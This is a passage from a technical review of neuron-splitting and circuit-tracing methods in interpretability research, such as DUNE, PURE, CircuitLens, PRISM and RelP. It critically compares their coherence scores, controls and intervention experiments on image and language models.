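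The C-Score measures whether a unit's strongest images look alike to the network being studied. It uses the 100 images that excite the unit most. For each one, it takes the layer's original activations at the position where the unit is most active, as a vector *e*. It then averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of images:

C = Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) / Σ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ

Both sums run over pairs of different images, and the weights *w* are larger for images that excite the unit more. The result is multiplied by 100.

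A unit with two concepts can have a higher C-Score than a unit with one. Suppose half of a unit's images show one concept and half show another, images of the same concept have identical vectors, and the vectors for the two concepts are at right angles. With equal weights, this unit scores 49. A unit with one broad concept, whose images have an average similarity of 0.4, scores 40.

SIM@1 checks whether a concept predicts the unit's activation. One image-and-text model helps to choose the concept that best explains the unit, and a larger model then estimates how strongly that concept is present in new images. The score is 100 times the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It covers all the test images, so it includes weak responses that the C-Score ignores.

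Three vision-language models, which take images and text as input, compared pairs of image grids and chose the more coherent one by majority vote. Each grid showed the nine images that most strongly activated one unit. The prompt allowed any shared property to count, including colour and texture. Each pair appeared twice, with the positions swapped, in case the models favoured one side.

Clarity is the average CLIP similarity among a unit's top 30 images. The table shows the original neurons, DUNE, the two best-scoring autoencoders, and semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (Semi-NMF), which approximates the activations as sums of learned directions with nonnegative weights.

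| | C-Score | SIM@1 | Comparisons won (%) | Clarity | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.49 | 42.79 | 59.91 | 84.3 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.18 | 25.67 | 78.12 | 55.90 | 78.28 |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.56 | 33.01 | 55.82 | 64.82 | 81.26 |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.92 | 31.80 | 57.00 | 65.53 | 82.86 |
| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.09 | 66.88 | 67.98 | 84.29 |

DUNE's subunits are clearly more coherent than the original neurons on every measure. The unchanged accuracy only reflects the exact reconstruction.

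DUNE's lead over the autoencoders depends on the measure. It is large on the C-Score, but that score uses the layer's own activations, which are a weighted sum of the same inputs that DUNE clusters, so images with similar contribution vectors will tend to count as similar. DUNE also leads on Clarity, a more independent measure, but by a smaller margin. A related CLIP measure splits the 30 images into two groups and scores how different the groups are. Lower is better, and DUNE (15.07) and the Matching Pursuit SAE (15.04) are practically tied.

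The lead on SIM@1 is about one point, not much more than the standard deviation across DUNE's three runs (0.85). All the SIM@1 scores are also low. A correlation of 0.34 means the chosen concept accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a typical subunit's activation.

The judges preferred Semi-NMF to everything else, including DUNE, yet Semi-NMF scores lower than the original neurons on Clarity, so the judges and the CLIP-based score clearly assess coherence differently. This may be partly because the two measures use different numbers of images. The judges may also have rewarded a shared texture that CLIP gives little weight.

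Bağcı and colleagues repeated the comparison on other networks and settings. On a transformer trained with class labels, DUNE won 79% of its comparisons and the judges ranked it first. But DUNE had the highest C-Score of the five splitting methods and the lowest SIM@1 in three settings: a larger DINOv2, a version with about half as many subunits, and ConvNeXtV2. ConvNeXtV2 matters for the hypothesis because it was the only convolutional network in the comparison, and the published tests of PURE and the 2025 method used only such networks. DUNE's SIM@1 on ConvNeXtV2 was 18.53, barely above the original neurons' 18.2, and the judges ranked it below three of the four autoencoders.

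Neither PURE nor the 2025 method has a score in any of these comparisons. Bağcı and colleagues list PURE in a table of methods and their properties but didn't run it, presumably because its virtual neurons are only labels. One could still score PURE by treating a virtual neuron as active whenever its centroid is the nearest one, and giving it the original neuron's activation. Without a score for PURE, we don't know how it compares with a sparse autoencoder, or whether DUNE's subunits are more coherent than PURE's clusters.

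### Splitting too finely

None of DUNE's main scores penalizes a method for splitting one concept into several. If a method splits a neuron that responds only to dogs into a terrier subunit and a poodle subunit, each subunit's images are more alike than the neuron's were. The C-Score and Clarity both rise, and the judges see more uniform image grids. SIM@1 may also rise, because "poodle" should predict the poodle subunit at least as well as "dog" predicted the neuron.

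PURE's test is better in this respect because its inter-cluster distance compares the parts of a neuron with each other, so the distance is small when one part responds to terriers and another to poodles. A similar comparison within each DUNE neuron would help show how many of its roughly eight subunits represent separate concepts.

Any such comparison still requires deciding how broad a concept may be. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons are not always distinguishable, since a higher-level concept may cover several narrower ones. For example, it classes a neuron for airplanes and airports as monosemantic and a neuron for doughnuts and carrots as polysemantic, though someone could reasonably call the second a food neuron.

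### What DUNE's controls rule out

More subunits might look more coherent simply because there are more of them. The random division of weights mentioned earlier is a test of this. Bağcı and colleagues also tried replacing parts of DUNE, with these results:

| Method | C-Score | SIM@1 | Judges' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.09 | 1 |
| DUNE with k-means instead of HDBSCAN | 52.67 | 35.56 | 2 |
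| Clusters of the layer's activations (HDBSCAN) | 80.08 | 25.68 | 3 |
| Random groups of weights | 35.71 | 13.42 | 4 |
| Clusters of the layer's activations (k-means) | 78.57 | 27.30 | 5 |

The random subunits score slightly below the original neurons on C-Score and gain only about three points on SIM@1. The number of units therefore explains almost none of DUNE's improvement, and the contribution vectors must contain information about which images are alike. This comparison is the strongest image result in favour of splitting by cause.

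The same table gives a good reason to distrust the C-Score. Two variants cluster the layer's activations directly and use each cluster's average as a feature. They get by far the highest C-Scores, as Bağcı and colleagues expected, because the score measures similarity in the same space as the clustering. But the judges ranked the k-means variant last, below the random split.

Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowers DUNE's C-Score by 12 points, to below that of the Matching Pursuit SAE, but slightly improves SIM@1. Other settings involve a similar trade-off. In a smaller configuration, compressing the contribution vectors before clustering them lowered the C-Score from 62.72 to 54.24 and raised SIM@1 from 28.64 to 39.18. All the variants scored far above the random split, so the general finding is robust, but how DUNE ranks against the best autoencoders depends on the choice of settings and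 score.

Choosing ρ, the threshold for dividing weights, separately for each neuron made little difference. In the same configuration, using one value for all neurons gave C-Scores between 61.86 and 64.51 when the value was below 1, and 50.07 when it was 1.

DUNE was also more stable than the autoencoders. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data, matched up the features from each pair of runs, and measured their average similarity. DUNE scored 91.66%, compared with 86.85% for the Archetypal SAE and 13.32% for the standard SAE. But the autoencoders started from different random values each time, while DUNE has no random starting values and repeated the same calculation. Its score fell short of 100% only because of small numerical differences in the clustering and a penalty for runs that found different numbers of subunits. Not needing a random start is an advantage,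 but the test doesn't show whether DUNE would find the same subunits in a different sample of images.

### Do the weights add anything?

PURE outperformed activation clustering, but either of two differences between the methods could explain the improvement. PURE uses the layer below instead of the neuron's own layer, and it multiplies each activation by its effect on the neuron. The lower layer's activations may just be easier to cluster.

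The two explanations are closer than they seem. Over a single linear layer, let *q* and *q*′ be the lower layer's activations on two images, and *w*ᵢ the weight from lower neuron *i*. The squared distance between the relevance vectors is

Σ *w*ᵢ² (*q*ᵢ − *q*′ᵢ)²

Without the weights, the squared distance would be Σ (*q*ᵢ − *q*′ᵢ)². For clustering, a relevance vector is therefore the lower layer's activations with each entry scaled by the size of its weight, regardless of sign. If all of a neuron's weights were the same size, clustering its relevance vectors would give the same groups as clustering the activations directly.

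The weights help when some lower neurons vary a lot between images but barely affect the neuron being split. Suppose the layer below the dog-and-maze neuron also contains the sky neuron from earlier, with a weight of 0 and an activation of 6 outdoors and 0 indoors. An indoor dog and an outdoor dog are 6 apart in the lower layer's activations, while the indoor dog and an indoor maze are only about 5 apart. Clustering the activations could easily group the images by setting. The two dogs have identical relevance vectors, and the maze's vector is 4.4 away from theirs.

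The obvious way to test whether the weights are needed is to cluster the lower layer's activations alone, using the same reference images and keeping everything else the same. Neither Dreyer and colleagues nor Bağcı and colleagues report this control. DUNE's activation-clustering variants can't replace it, because they use the neuron's own layer and also build their features differently. The random split shows that the groups matter, but not that the weights were needed to find them.

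The comparison with autoencoders has a similar weakness. DUNE's subunits use the 3,072 inputs to the last layer, whereas the autoencoders receive only its 768 outputs, which may have lost some of the differences between concepts. Another baseline, a transcoder (a network trained to predict a layer's output from its input), also received all 3,072 inputs, but its C-Score was only 35.79. So the extra information isn't enough by itself, but an autoencoder trained on those inputs would be a fairer comparison.

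If clustering without the weights worked equally well, the coherence results would show only that different kinds of pictures activate different neurons in the layer below. That would still help label a neuron's responses, but it would not support the more specific claim that the concepts separate because the method traces what caused each response.

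## Do the split features look coherent in language models?

Researchers can crop a photograph to the part that activated a neuron, but trimming a text is harder because a unit's activity on one word may depend on another word many positions earlier. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, one unit is active on words that refer to things the text has already mentioned or marks as familiar. These words seem to follow no general pattern until the reader notices clues such as "the", "this" and "former".

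This example comes from *Circuit Insights*, in which Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues introduce CircuitLens, a method that traces a unit's activation to earlier words as well as earlier units. DUNE is simpler and looks at one token at a time. It clusters the inputs the unit receives at that token, after attention has brought in information from the rest of the text. That may be enough to sort the unit's responses, but it doesn't show which words caused them.

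### Tracing transcoder features

CircuitLens splits the features of a transcoder trained to imitate an MLP block, not the model's own neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

Each feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines which inputs activate the feature, and the decoder vector is what an active feature adds to the model's representation of the token. An earlier feature's contribution to a later one is therefore

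activation of earlier feature × (its decoder vector · later feature's encoder vector)

The product of the two vectors is the same for every input, so it corresponds to the weight in the five-input example. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also account for the attention and normalization steps between the two features, treating them as fixed for the given text, much as RelP does.

A similar formula measures how much one attention head contributes to the feature from one earlier token. It multiplies the head's attention weight on that token by the amount the copied information would add to the feature.

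Weights alone can mislead here too. One Gemma feature responds to forms of the word "all", but the words with the strongest weights to it are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Tracing gives more sensible causes on the prompt "The team completed all". The word "all" contributes 8.91, and an earlier feature that detects it contributes 8.03.

Transcoders make this tracing convenient, but they only approximate the model. Bağcı and colleagues tested three published transcoders on one layer of a smaller model, Gemma 3 270M. The transcoders accounted for 54% to 68% of the variation in the layer's output, so a circuit made of transcoder features can leave out much of what an MLP block does.

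### Grouping texts by shared causes

For each feature, CircuitLens samples 100 texts from the whole range of activations, whereas PURE uses only the strongest activations. The sampling gives extra weight to rare, high activations so that the many weak ones don't dominate the sample. For each text, CircuitLens then lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed significantly to the activation. Each attention head's entry includes how far back it attended, so the same head attending two tokens back and ten tokens back counts as two causes.

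A frequency filter removes any cause that appears in too few of the texts. This reduces noise, but it could also hide a rare concept. If the minimum were 5 texts in 100 and a concept appeared in only 3, the filter would remove every cause specific to that concept.

CircuitLens compares the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of causes that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. One Gemma feature is active in some texts where a body part is about to appear, and in others on expressions with dashes. Suppose, as a simplified version, that three texts have these causes:

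- **Text A:** medicine, anatomy, joints, the word "our"
- **Text B:** medicine, anatomy, joints, an attention head looking two tokens back
- **Text C:** medicine, dashes, hyphenated phrases

Texts A and B share three of five causes, so their similarity is 0.6. Texts A and C share one of six, which gives about 0.17. Without the medicine feature, which all three texts share, the similarities would fall to 2/4 = 0.5 and 0. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found a few features that contributed to most texts, and filtering out rare causes doesn't remove these.

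The lists also omit the size of each contribution, so a major cause counts the same as a minor one. DUNE's contribution vectors keep the sizes.

The grouping uses DBSCAN, a relative of DUNE's HDBSCAN that also leaves isolated texts out, although an appendix names HDBSCAN instead. Both algorithms determine the number of clusters automatically, but the distance setting strongly affects that number. At a setting of 0.8, the texts for a feature that responds to colours form a single cluster. At 0.7, texts about white clothes form one cluster and texts about green or black boxes and bags form another, while those about a blue frock, a grey mouse and some white flowers belong to neither.

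All of these texts share causes related to colours and materials, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues think a single cluster describes the feature better. They still used 0.7 in their experiments, and acknowledge that it often subdivides a monosemantic feature, so their cluster counts are a poor measure of polysemanticity. Features averaged 1.05 clusters in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21.

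### What the FADE scores measure

After clustering, CircuitLens cuts each text down to the words that activated the feature or contributed strongly through attention. The full version also shows which of the model's next words the feature influenced. A language model describes each cluster from these fragments, then merges the descriptions into one sentence for the whole feature.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues evaluated the merged sentences with FADE, which uses a language model as a judge and produces four scores:

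- **Clarity.** A language model writes new texts from the description. The score is high if they activate the feature much more strongly than ordinary texts do. (This is unrelated to the CLIP score of the same name.)
- **Responsiveness.** The judge rates how well ordinary texts match the description. The score is high if the matching texts activate the feature more strongly.
- **Purity.** This uses the same ratings to measure whether the feature is active only on matching texts.
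- **Faithfulness.** The test strengthens, reverses or removes the feature, and the judge checks whether the concept becomes more or less common in the model's output.

The evaluation covers ten layers of Gemma-2-2B, and the table gives averages over them. One comparison method, MaxAct*, shows a language model 15 strongly activating texts with the active words marked, without clustering the texts. Another uses existing descriptions from the website Neuronpedia.

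| Method | Text searched | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens (full) | 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens (full) plus words found from the weights | 24 million tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens (full) | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| MaxAct* | 2.3 billion tokens | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | – | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

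None of these methods scored above 0.07 on faithfulness. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy in the model, since changing one transcoder feature rarely has much effect.

When CircuitLens and MaxAct* used the same large dataset, CircuitLens scored clearly higher on Clarity and slightly higher on Purity. But besides clustering, CircuitLens also removes irrelevant words and adds information about the output, and no variant removes only the clustering. The results by layer suggest that clustering isn't the main reason for the improvement. The largest gap in Clarity, 0.82 against 0.49, is in layer 0, where features average 1.05 clusters and there is almost nothing to split. In layer 7, with 4.5 clusters per feature, the scores are 0.64 and 0.48. This evidence is only suggestive because the cluster counts may come from the smaller dataset.

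FADE would also miss many bad splits, because it scores only the merged description. If CircuitLens divided the colour feature's texts at random, the language model could still describe every group as colours, and the merged description would be just as good.

### DUNE's subunits on text

Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to the outputs of MLP blocks in two small language models, Gemma 3 270M (layers 13 and 16) and Qwen3 0.6B (layer 21). For Gemma, they aimed for about 25 subunits per neuron to match the number of features in the autoencoders. The subunits again add up exactly to the original neurons, so the models' predictions don't change.

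They used four tests of coherence. In AutoInterp, a language model describes a unit from texts that activate it, and a judge uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the unit. Simulation tests whether a description predicts *how strongly* the unit responds across a new passage. The other two tests need no description. In the Intruder test, a judge sees four passages that activate the unit and one that doesn't, and tries to pick the odd one out. The Embedding test measures whether a separate text encoder can distinguish activating passages from others.

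The table shows the results for Gemma layer 16 under the standard protocols. BatchTopK is one of the autoencoders Bağcı and colleagues trained, and the transcoder is the version that did best on the first three tests.

| | AutoInterp | Intruder | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 62.1 | 20.3 | 66.9 | 1.5 |
| DUNE | 75.9 | 20.8 | 69.5 | 8.3 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 80.7 | 27.8 | 83.0 | 7.0 |
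| Published transcoder | 80.7 | 32.3 | 84.7 | 4.7 |

DUNE's subunits are much easier to describe than the original neurons, and they have the highest Simulation score of any method on this layer. But several autoencoders and transcoders do better on the other three tests. DUNE is especially weak on the Intruder test, where the judge picked the odd passage out of five at close to the 20% rate expected from guessing.

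Even DUNE's winning Simulation score, 8.3, is low. Such scores are usually correlations, and if 8.3 means a correlation of 0.083, the descriptions account for less than 1% of the variation in a typical subunit's activation. DUNE also trails in the other two settings, scoring 8.1 to BatchTopK's 10.1 on Gemma layer 13 and 4.9 to the Matching Pursuit SAE's 7.1 on Qwen.

The Embedding test results for Qwen are also odd, because the original neurons score 69.8, higher than DUNE (68.5) and the four autoencoders (between 58 and 60). Either splitting neurons made them less coherent in this model, or the test measures something other than whether a unit has one meaning.

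Bağcı and colleagues report a control with randomly divided weights for images, but not for text. This makes DUNE's gain of nearly 14 points on AutoInterp harder to interpret, particularly because the text experiment used three times as many subunits per neuron as the main image experiment.

### Why the activation threshold matters

The standard AutoInterp protocol counts a unit as active if its activation exceeds 1% of its maximum. This works reasonably well for sparse autoencoders, whose features are exactly zero on most tokens. DUNE's subunits are rarely zero, so they count as active on many texts they barely respond to.

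For example, the maze subunit described earlier had an activation of 4.70 on a maze and 0.60 on a dog. If 4.70 is its maximum, the 1% threshold is 0.047, so the subunit counts as active on the dog. A judge who knew only that the subunit responds to mazes would predict no response to the dog, and the test would count this as an error. With a threshold of 25%, or about 1.18, the same prediction would be correct.

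Bağcı and colleagues tried thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% on Gemma layer 16. At 25%, DUNE's AutoInterp score rose to 85.5, the highest of any method at that threshold. At 75%, its Intruder score rose to 38.3, still below BatchTopK's 42.6. Its Embedding score reached 77.3 but stayed below the scores of the best alternatives. The researchers sampled units separately for each combination of test and threshold, so some of the changes may come from testing different subunits.

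A higher threshold makes sense for naming what a subunit mainly responds to, but the later layers also receive the weak responses. Suppose one of a neuron's 25 subunits has an activation of 5 and the other 24 each have 0.3. The weak responses add up to 7.2, more than half of the neuron's total. If each subunit's maximum is about 5, a 25% threshold would ignore all 24 weak responses.

A unit can have a high AutoInterp score and still have more than one meaning. One original Gemma neuron scores 0.93 with the description "mathematical limits and infinity", yet the passages that activate it include one about a chicken-and-waffle restaurant and another about someone on the no-fly list. DUNE split this neuron into 24 subunits. Bağcı and colleagues show the six sampled for their AutoInterp test, which respond to things like mathematical notation, sports scores, copyright notices and wailing. These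 look like separate concepts. For another neuron, however, one subunit responds to HTML code and another to font settings, and a single "web design" subunit might have been enough.

### Separating meanings without tracing causes

The simplest alternative is to cluster the texts themselves. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and use a separate text encoder to turn each excerpt into a vector. They sort the vectors into five clusters with k-means, and a language model describes each cluster. They use five clusters for every unit, but treat a unit as monosemantic if its descriptions are very similar.

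PRISM works on both ordinary neurons and sparse autoencoder features. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, its descriptions of one neuron covered quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, although earlier work had labelled that neuron as possibly monosemantic.

Kopf and colleagues test a description by generating texts that match it and comparing the unit's activations on those texts with its activations on control texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the unit more strongly than a control text, so 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL, the best of a unit's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, and the mean over all five was 0.65. With descriptions written for other units, the two figures fell to 0.65 and 0.52.

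The descriptions clearly contain information about the units. But choosing the best of five inflates the score, since even descriptions of the wrong unit reach 0.65 that way. The mean score of 0.65 is a better guide to whether all five meanings are real, and it is only moderately above chance. Still, according to *Circuit Insights*, PRISM consistently outperformed two methods that give each unit only one description.

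Clustering by meaning and clustering by cause should fail in different ways. PRISM's text encoder represents a whole excerpt of up to 512 tokens, so PRISM might sort the excerpts for a unit that detects commas into clusters about sport, cooking and law. The language model that writes the descriptions could correct this, because its input shows which words were active. Clustering by cause would avoid the problem if the same earlier units detected the comma each time.

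A text encoder could make the opposite error with the Gemma feature for body parts and dashes. Another cluster of this feature's texts contains abbreviations and the word "at", and its causes also include many medical features. The encoder might group these texts with the ones about body parts because both are medical, even though their other causes differ.

NeuronScope and NeuronLens also leave out causes. NeuronScope uses several language-model agents to refine a neuron's descriptions, and NeuronLens assigns concepts to different ranges of a neuron's activation. Such ranges would do little to separate the concepts in the dog-and-maze neuron, which responds almost equally to dogs and mazes.

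It would be useful to test which kind of clustering works better. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that grouping texts by meaning is not always sufficient because it ignores causes, but they don't test this. DUNE's comparison with clusters of raw activations covers only images. The test would use the same units, texts and number of clusters for both kinds of clustering, have the same language model write the descriptions, and score each cluster's description separately.

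A test that judges similarity with a text encoder, as the Embedding test does, would favour clusters made with a text encoder, just as the C-Score favoured clusters of the layer's own activations. A fairer test would check whether each description predicts the unit's response to new texts.

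## What happens when the traced neurons are changed

A coherence score can be high even if the tracing picked out the wrong causes, because photographs of dogs differ from photographs of mazes in many ways that don't affect the neuron. Changing the earlier neurons tests directly whether they affect it.

Interventions can test whether tracing finds the neurons that matter, and whether changing one part of a split neuron changes only one concept. Most of the published experiments test the first, but a method could find those neurons and still split them badly.

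### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset. Activation patching instead uses the neuron's activation on a second input.

The measured effect depends on the replacement value. In the five-input example, the fur neuron has an activation of 3 on the dog image and 0.2 on the maze image, and the dog-and-maze neuron has an activation of 5.45 on the dog image. Setting the fur neuron to zero lowers the dog-and-maze neuron's activation to 2.45. Setting the fur neuron to its average over the two images, 1.6, lowers that activation only to 4.05, and patching in its value from the maze image lowers it to 2.65. Each result correctly measures the fur neuron's effect relative to a different baseline.

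In a language model, researchers usually measure the effect on the output. They choose a number *L* that describes the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers one next word to another. The effect of a component *n* is then the average, over many pairs of prompts, of

*L*(first prompt, with *n* set to its value on the second prompt) − *L*(first prompt)

Every component needs its own run of the model, which is expensive when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity from the gradient of *L*:

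(activation on second prompt − activation on first prompt) × gradient

This estimate takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. It is exact if the rest of the network is linear but can be badly wrong otherwise. For the earlier neuron with contributions of +10 and −9, the gradient gives an estimated drop in activation of 10 when the first input is removed, but the actual drop is 1.

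### How well tracing predicts the effect of patching

RelP keeps the difference in activation and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. To test it, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts in which one person gives an object to another and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt in each pair swaps the two people's roles. They patched the components of eight language models and correlated the measured effects with the gradient-based estimates and with RelP's. The residual stream in the table is each token's vector, to which every layer adds its output.

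| Model | MLP: gradient | MLP: RelP | Attention: gradient | Attention: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
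| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

RelP was closer than the plain gradient to the measured effects in 23 of the 24 comparisons, all except attention in GPT-2 Small. The gap was widest for MLP outputs, but it varied greatly by model. The plain gradient was useless in GPT-2 Large and nearly as good as RelP in Gemma2-2B. For attention, RelP's improvement was smaller in most models, and the experiments did not use the rule that holds attention weights fixed.

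RelP does worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.62. One model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method works on larger models.

The correlations are also weak evidence about individual neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues summed the scores over all the dimensions of each component before comparing them, so the test shows whether RelP finds the right layers and token positions. The correlations could be high even if RelP ranked the neurons within a layer poorly.

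None of this affects DUNE, whose contribution vectors cover a single linear layer. The choice of tracing method matters for longer traces, such as whole upstream circuits in a transformer.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

Many researchers prefer sparse autoencoders because circuits made of neurons have seemed far too large. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same in Pythia-70M, on a task where the model has to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. About 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it.

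Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, got a very different result on the same kind of task in Llama 3.1 8B. One of their prompts is "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". They ranked the neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts, then tested the top-ranked neurons, which make up the circuit, on 40 other pairs. The preference for the right verb should survive mean ablation of everything outside the circuit but disappear under mean ablation of the circuit.

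About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. The circuit may contain fewer than 200 distinct neurons, because the count treats one neuron at two token positions as two.

Two changes explain the difference from earlier work. The first is counting an MLP block's activations as neurons, whereas earlier comparisons used its outputs. The block applies an activation function to each value in a long list, and its last linear layer then mixes the resulting activations into a shorter list of outputs. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs.

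The second change is the attribution method. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. RelP removed the remaining difference in size.

Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because of the activation function. It acts on each activation separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with individual neurons. The outputs have no such function, so they may well be arbitrary mixtures, like the rotated features (*A* − *B*)/√2 and (*A* + *B*)/√2 in the earlier example.

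In transformers, DUNE splits these outputs and builds its contribution vectors from the activations that feed them, so a DUNE subunit is a weighted group of MLP neurons. If the explanation above is right, it might be simpler to interpret those neurons directly than to split the outputs they produce. This objection applies less to PURE, because the ResNet channels it was designed for come straight after a ReLU. The objection is also based on language models, whereas DUNE's main results are for images.

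The small circuits weaken the claim that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, at least for tracing this behaviour. They don't show that the neurons are monosemantic, because every prompt in the experiment was about verb agreement, and a neuron that also responded to an unrelated topic such as chemistry could still have been included. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons, and the attention layers apparently kept working normally.

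Arora and colleagues then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Tracing identified 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

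In a larger set of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These results show that a neuron can have a specific effect. But the researchers selected the 23 neurons by hand and chose the multiplier for each group, so the example doesn't show how often tracing finds neurons with such specific effects.

### Tracing from neuron to neuron

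These experiments trace a model's output, but splitting a hidden neuron requires tracing the causes of its activation. Arora and colleagues come closer to this when they score the connections between neurons. They multiply the earlier neuron's activation by the gradient of the later neuron's activation, which they compute with RelP's linear approximations. This is almost the same calculation as in PURE. They then scale the result by how much the later neuron contributes to the output.

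The researchers started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, kept the strongest connections and ablated the other connections. Keeping about 100,000 connections preserved more than 80% of the preference for the right verb. Scores that counted only direct effects worked better than scores that included effects passing through other MLP neurons, which is reassuring for methods that trace effects only one step back.

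However, 100,000 connections among 1,000 neurons is an average of 100 per neuron, so a neuron's upstream circuit is apparently quite broad even for a simple grammatical task. Also, the check measured the effect at the output, so it shows that the connections matter to the verb but not that any particular neuron's activation was explained correctly.

### Neurons that can replace each other

Shilov and colleagues searched for groups of neurons without choosing a task first. They ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B and scored each MLP neuron by gradient times activation, this time for the model's most likely next word. They linked neurons that often ranked in the top five of their layers on the same prompts, then used an algorithm to find tightly linked groups, which they call communities.

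The researchers tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured the effect of each intervention with KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they move away from the original. A community passed on a prompt, for some set of layers, if removing it gave a divergence of at least 0.7 and keeping it while removing the other MLP neurons in those layers gave at most 0.2. Removing the layers' neurons also had to affect the predictions, since otherwise any group would seem sufficient. In all these tests except the first, the researchers left a few neurons in place because they are important on a large share of prompts.

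One community has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the six neurons it is "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", the results were:

| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove all MLP neurons except four always-active ones | 3.15 |
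| Keep only the six neurons and the four always-active ones | 0.053 |

Keeping only ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers preserves the prediction surprisingly well. Removing the six neurons does more damage than removing nearly all the neurons, possibly because those that remain push the prediction in the wrong direction when nothing counteracts them. Whatever the reason, the effect of an ablation depends on which other neurons are left in place.

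The neurons can also compensate for one another. On 100 prompts where the community had passed, the researchers tried every combination of the six neurons. Keeping only the strongest one gave a divergence of 0.68, compared with 4.56 when all six were removed. The divergence barely changed when that neuron was the only one removed, staying between 0.06 and 0.07. Other communities are more fragile. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

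This makes null results hard to interpret. If a researcher correctly split one of the six "an" neurons and switched off its "an" subunit, the output would barely change because the other five neurons would compensate, and the split would look like a failure. A test of splitting should measure the neuron's own activation as well as the output.

Communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts, at least four layers on 8.7%, and at least twelve on 3.3%. Shuffling the neurons between communities still gave about 3%, so some of the coverage would arise by chance. The remaining prompts may depend on larger groups, or the search may have missed the right ones. The search used only the final token position, and for any one setting it could put each neuron in only one community, although a polysemantic neuron may belong in several.

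The image experiments left open whether tracing finds more than activations alone would, and a smaller comparison helps answer this. Gradient times activation explained 9.94% of prompts, while three scores based on activations without gradients explained between 2.5% and 2.8%, slightly less than the shuffled communities. Knowing how strongly a neuron affects the prediction was therefore essential here. The comparison did not include RelP, and it tested finding important neurons, not sorting a neuron's responses into concepts.

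Shilov and colleagues also checked their scores against arithmetic neurons that another team had identified in layer 18 by a different method. The 40 highest-scoring neurons for each task included 17 of the 28 known ones for ordinary addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random from that layer would usually include none. But in every task, at least half of the top 40 were not on the other team's list. These extra neurons may be errors, or the other method may have missed them.

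### Deleting concept circuits in image models

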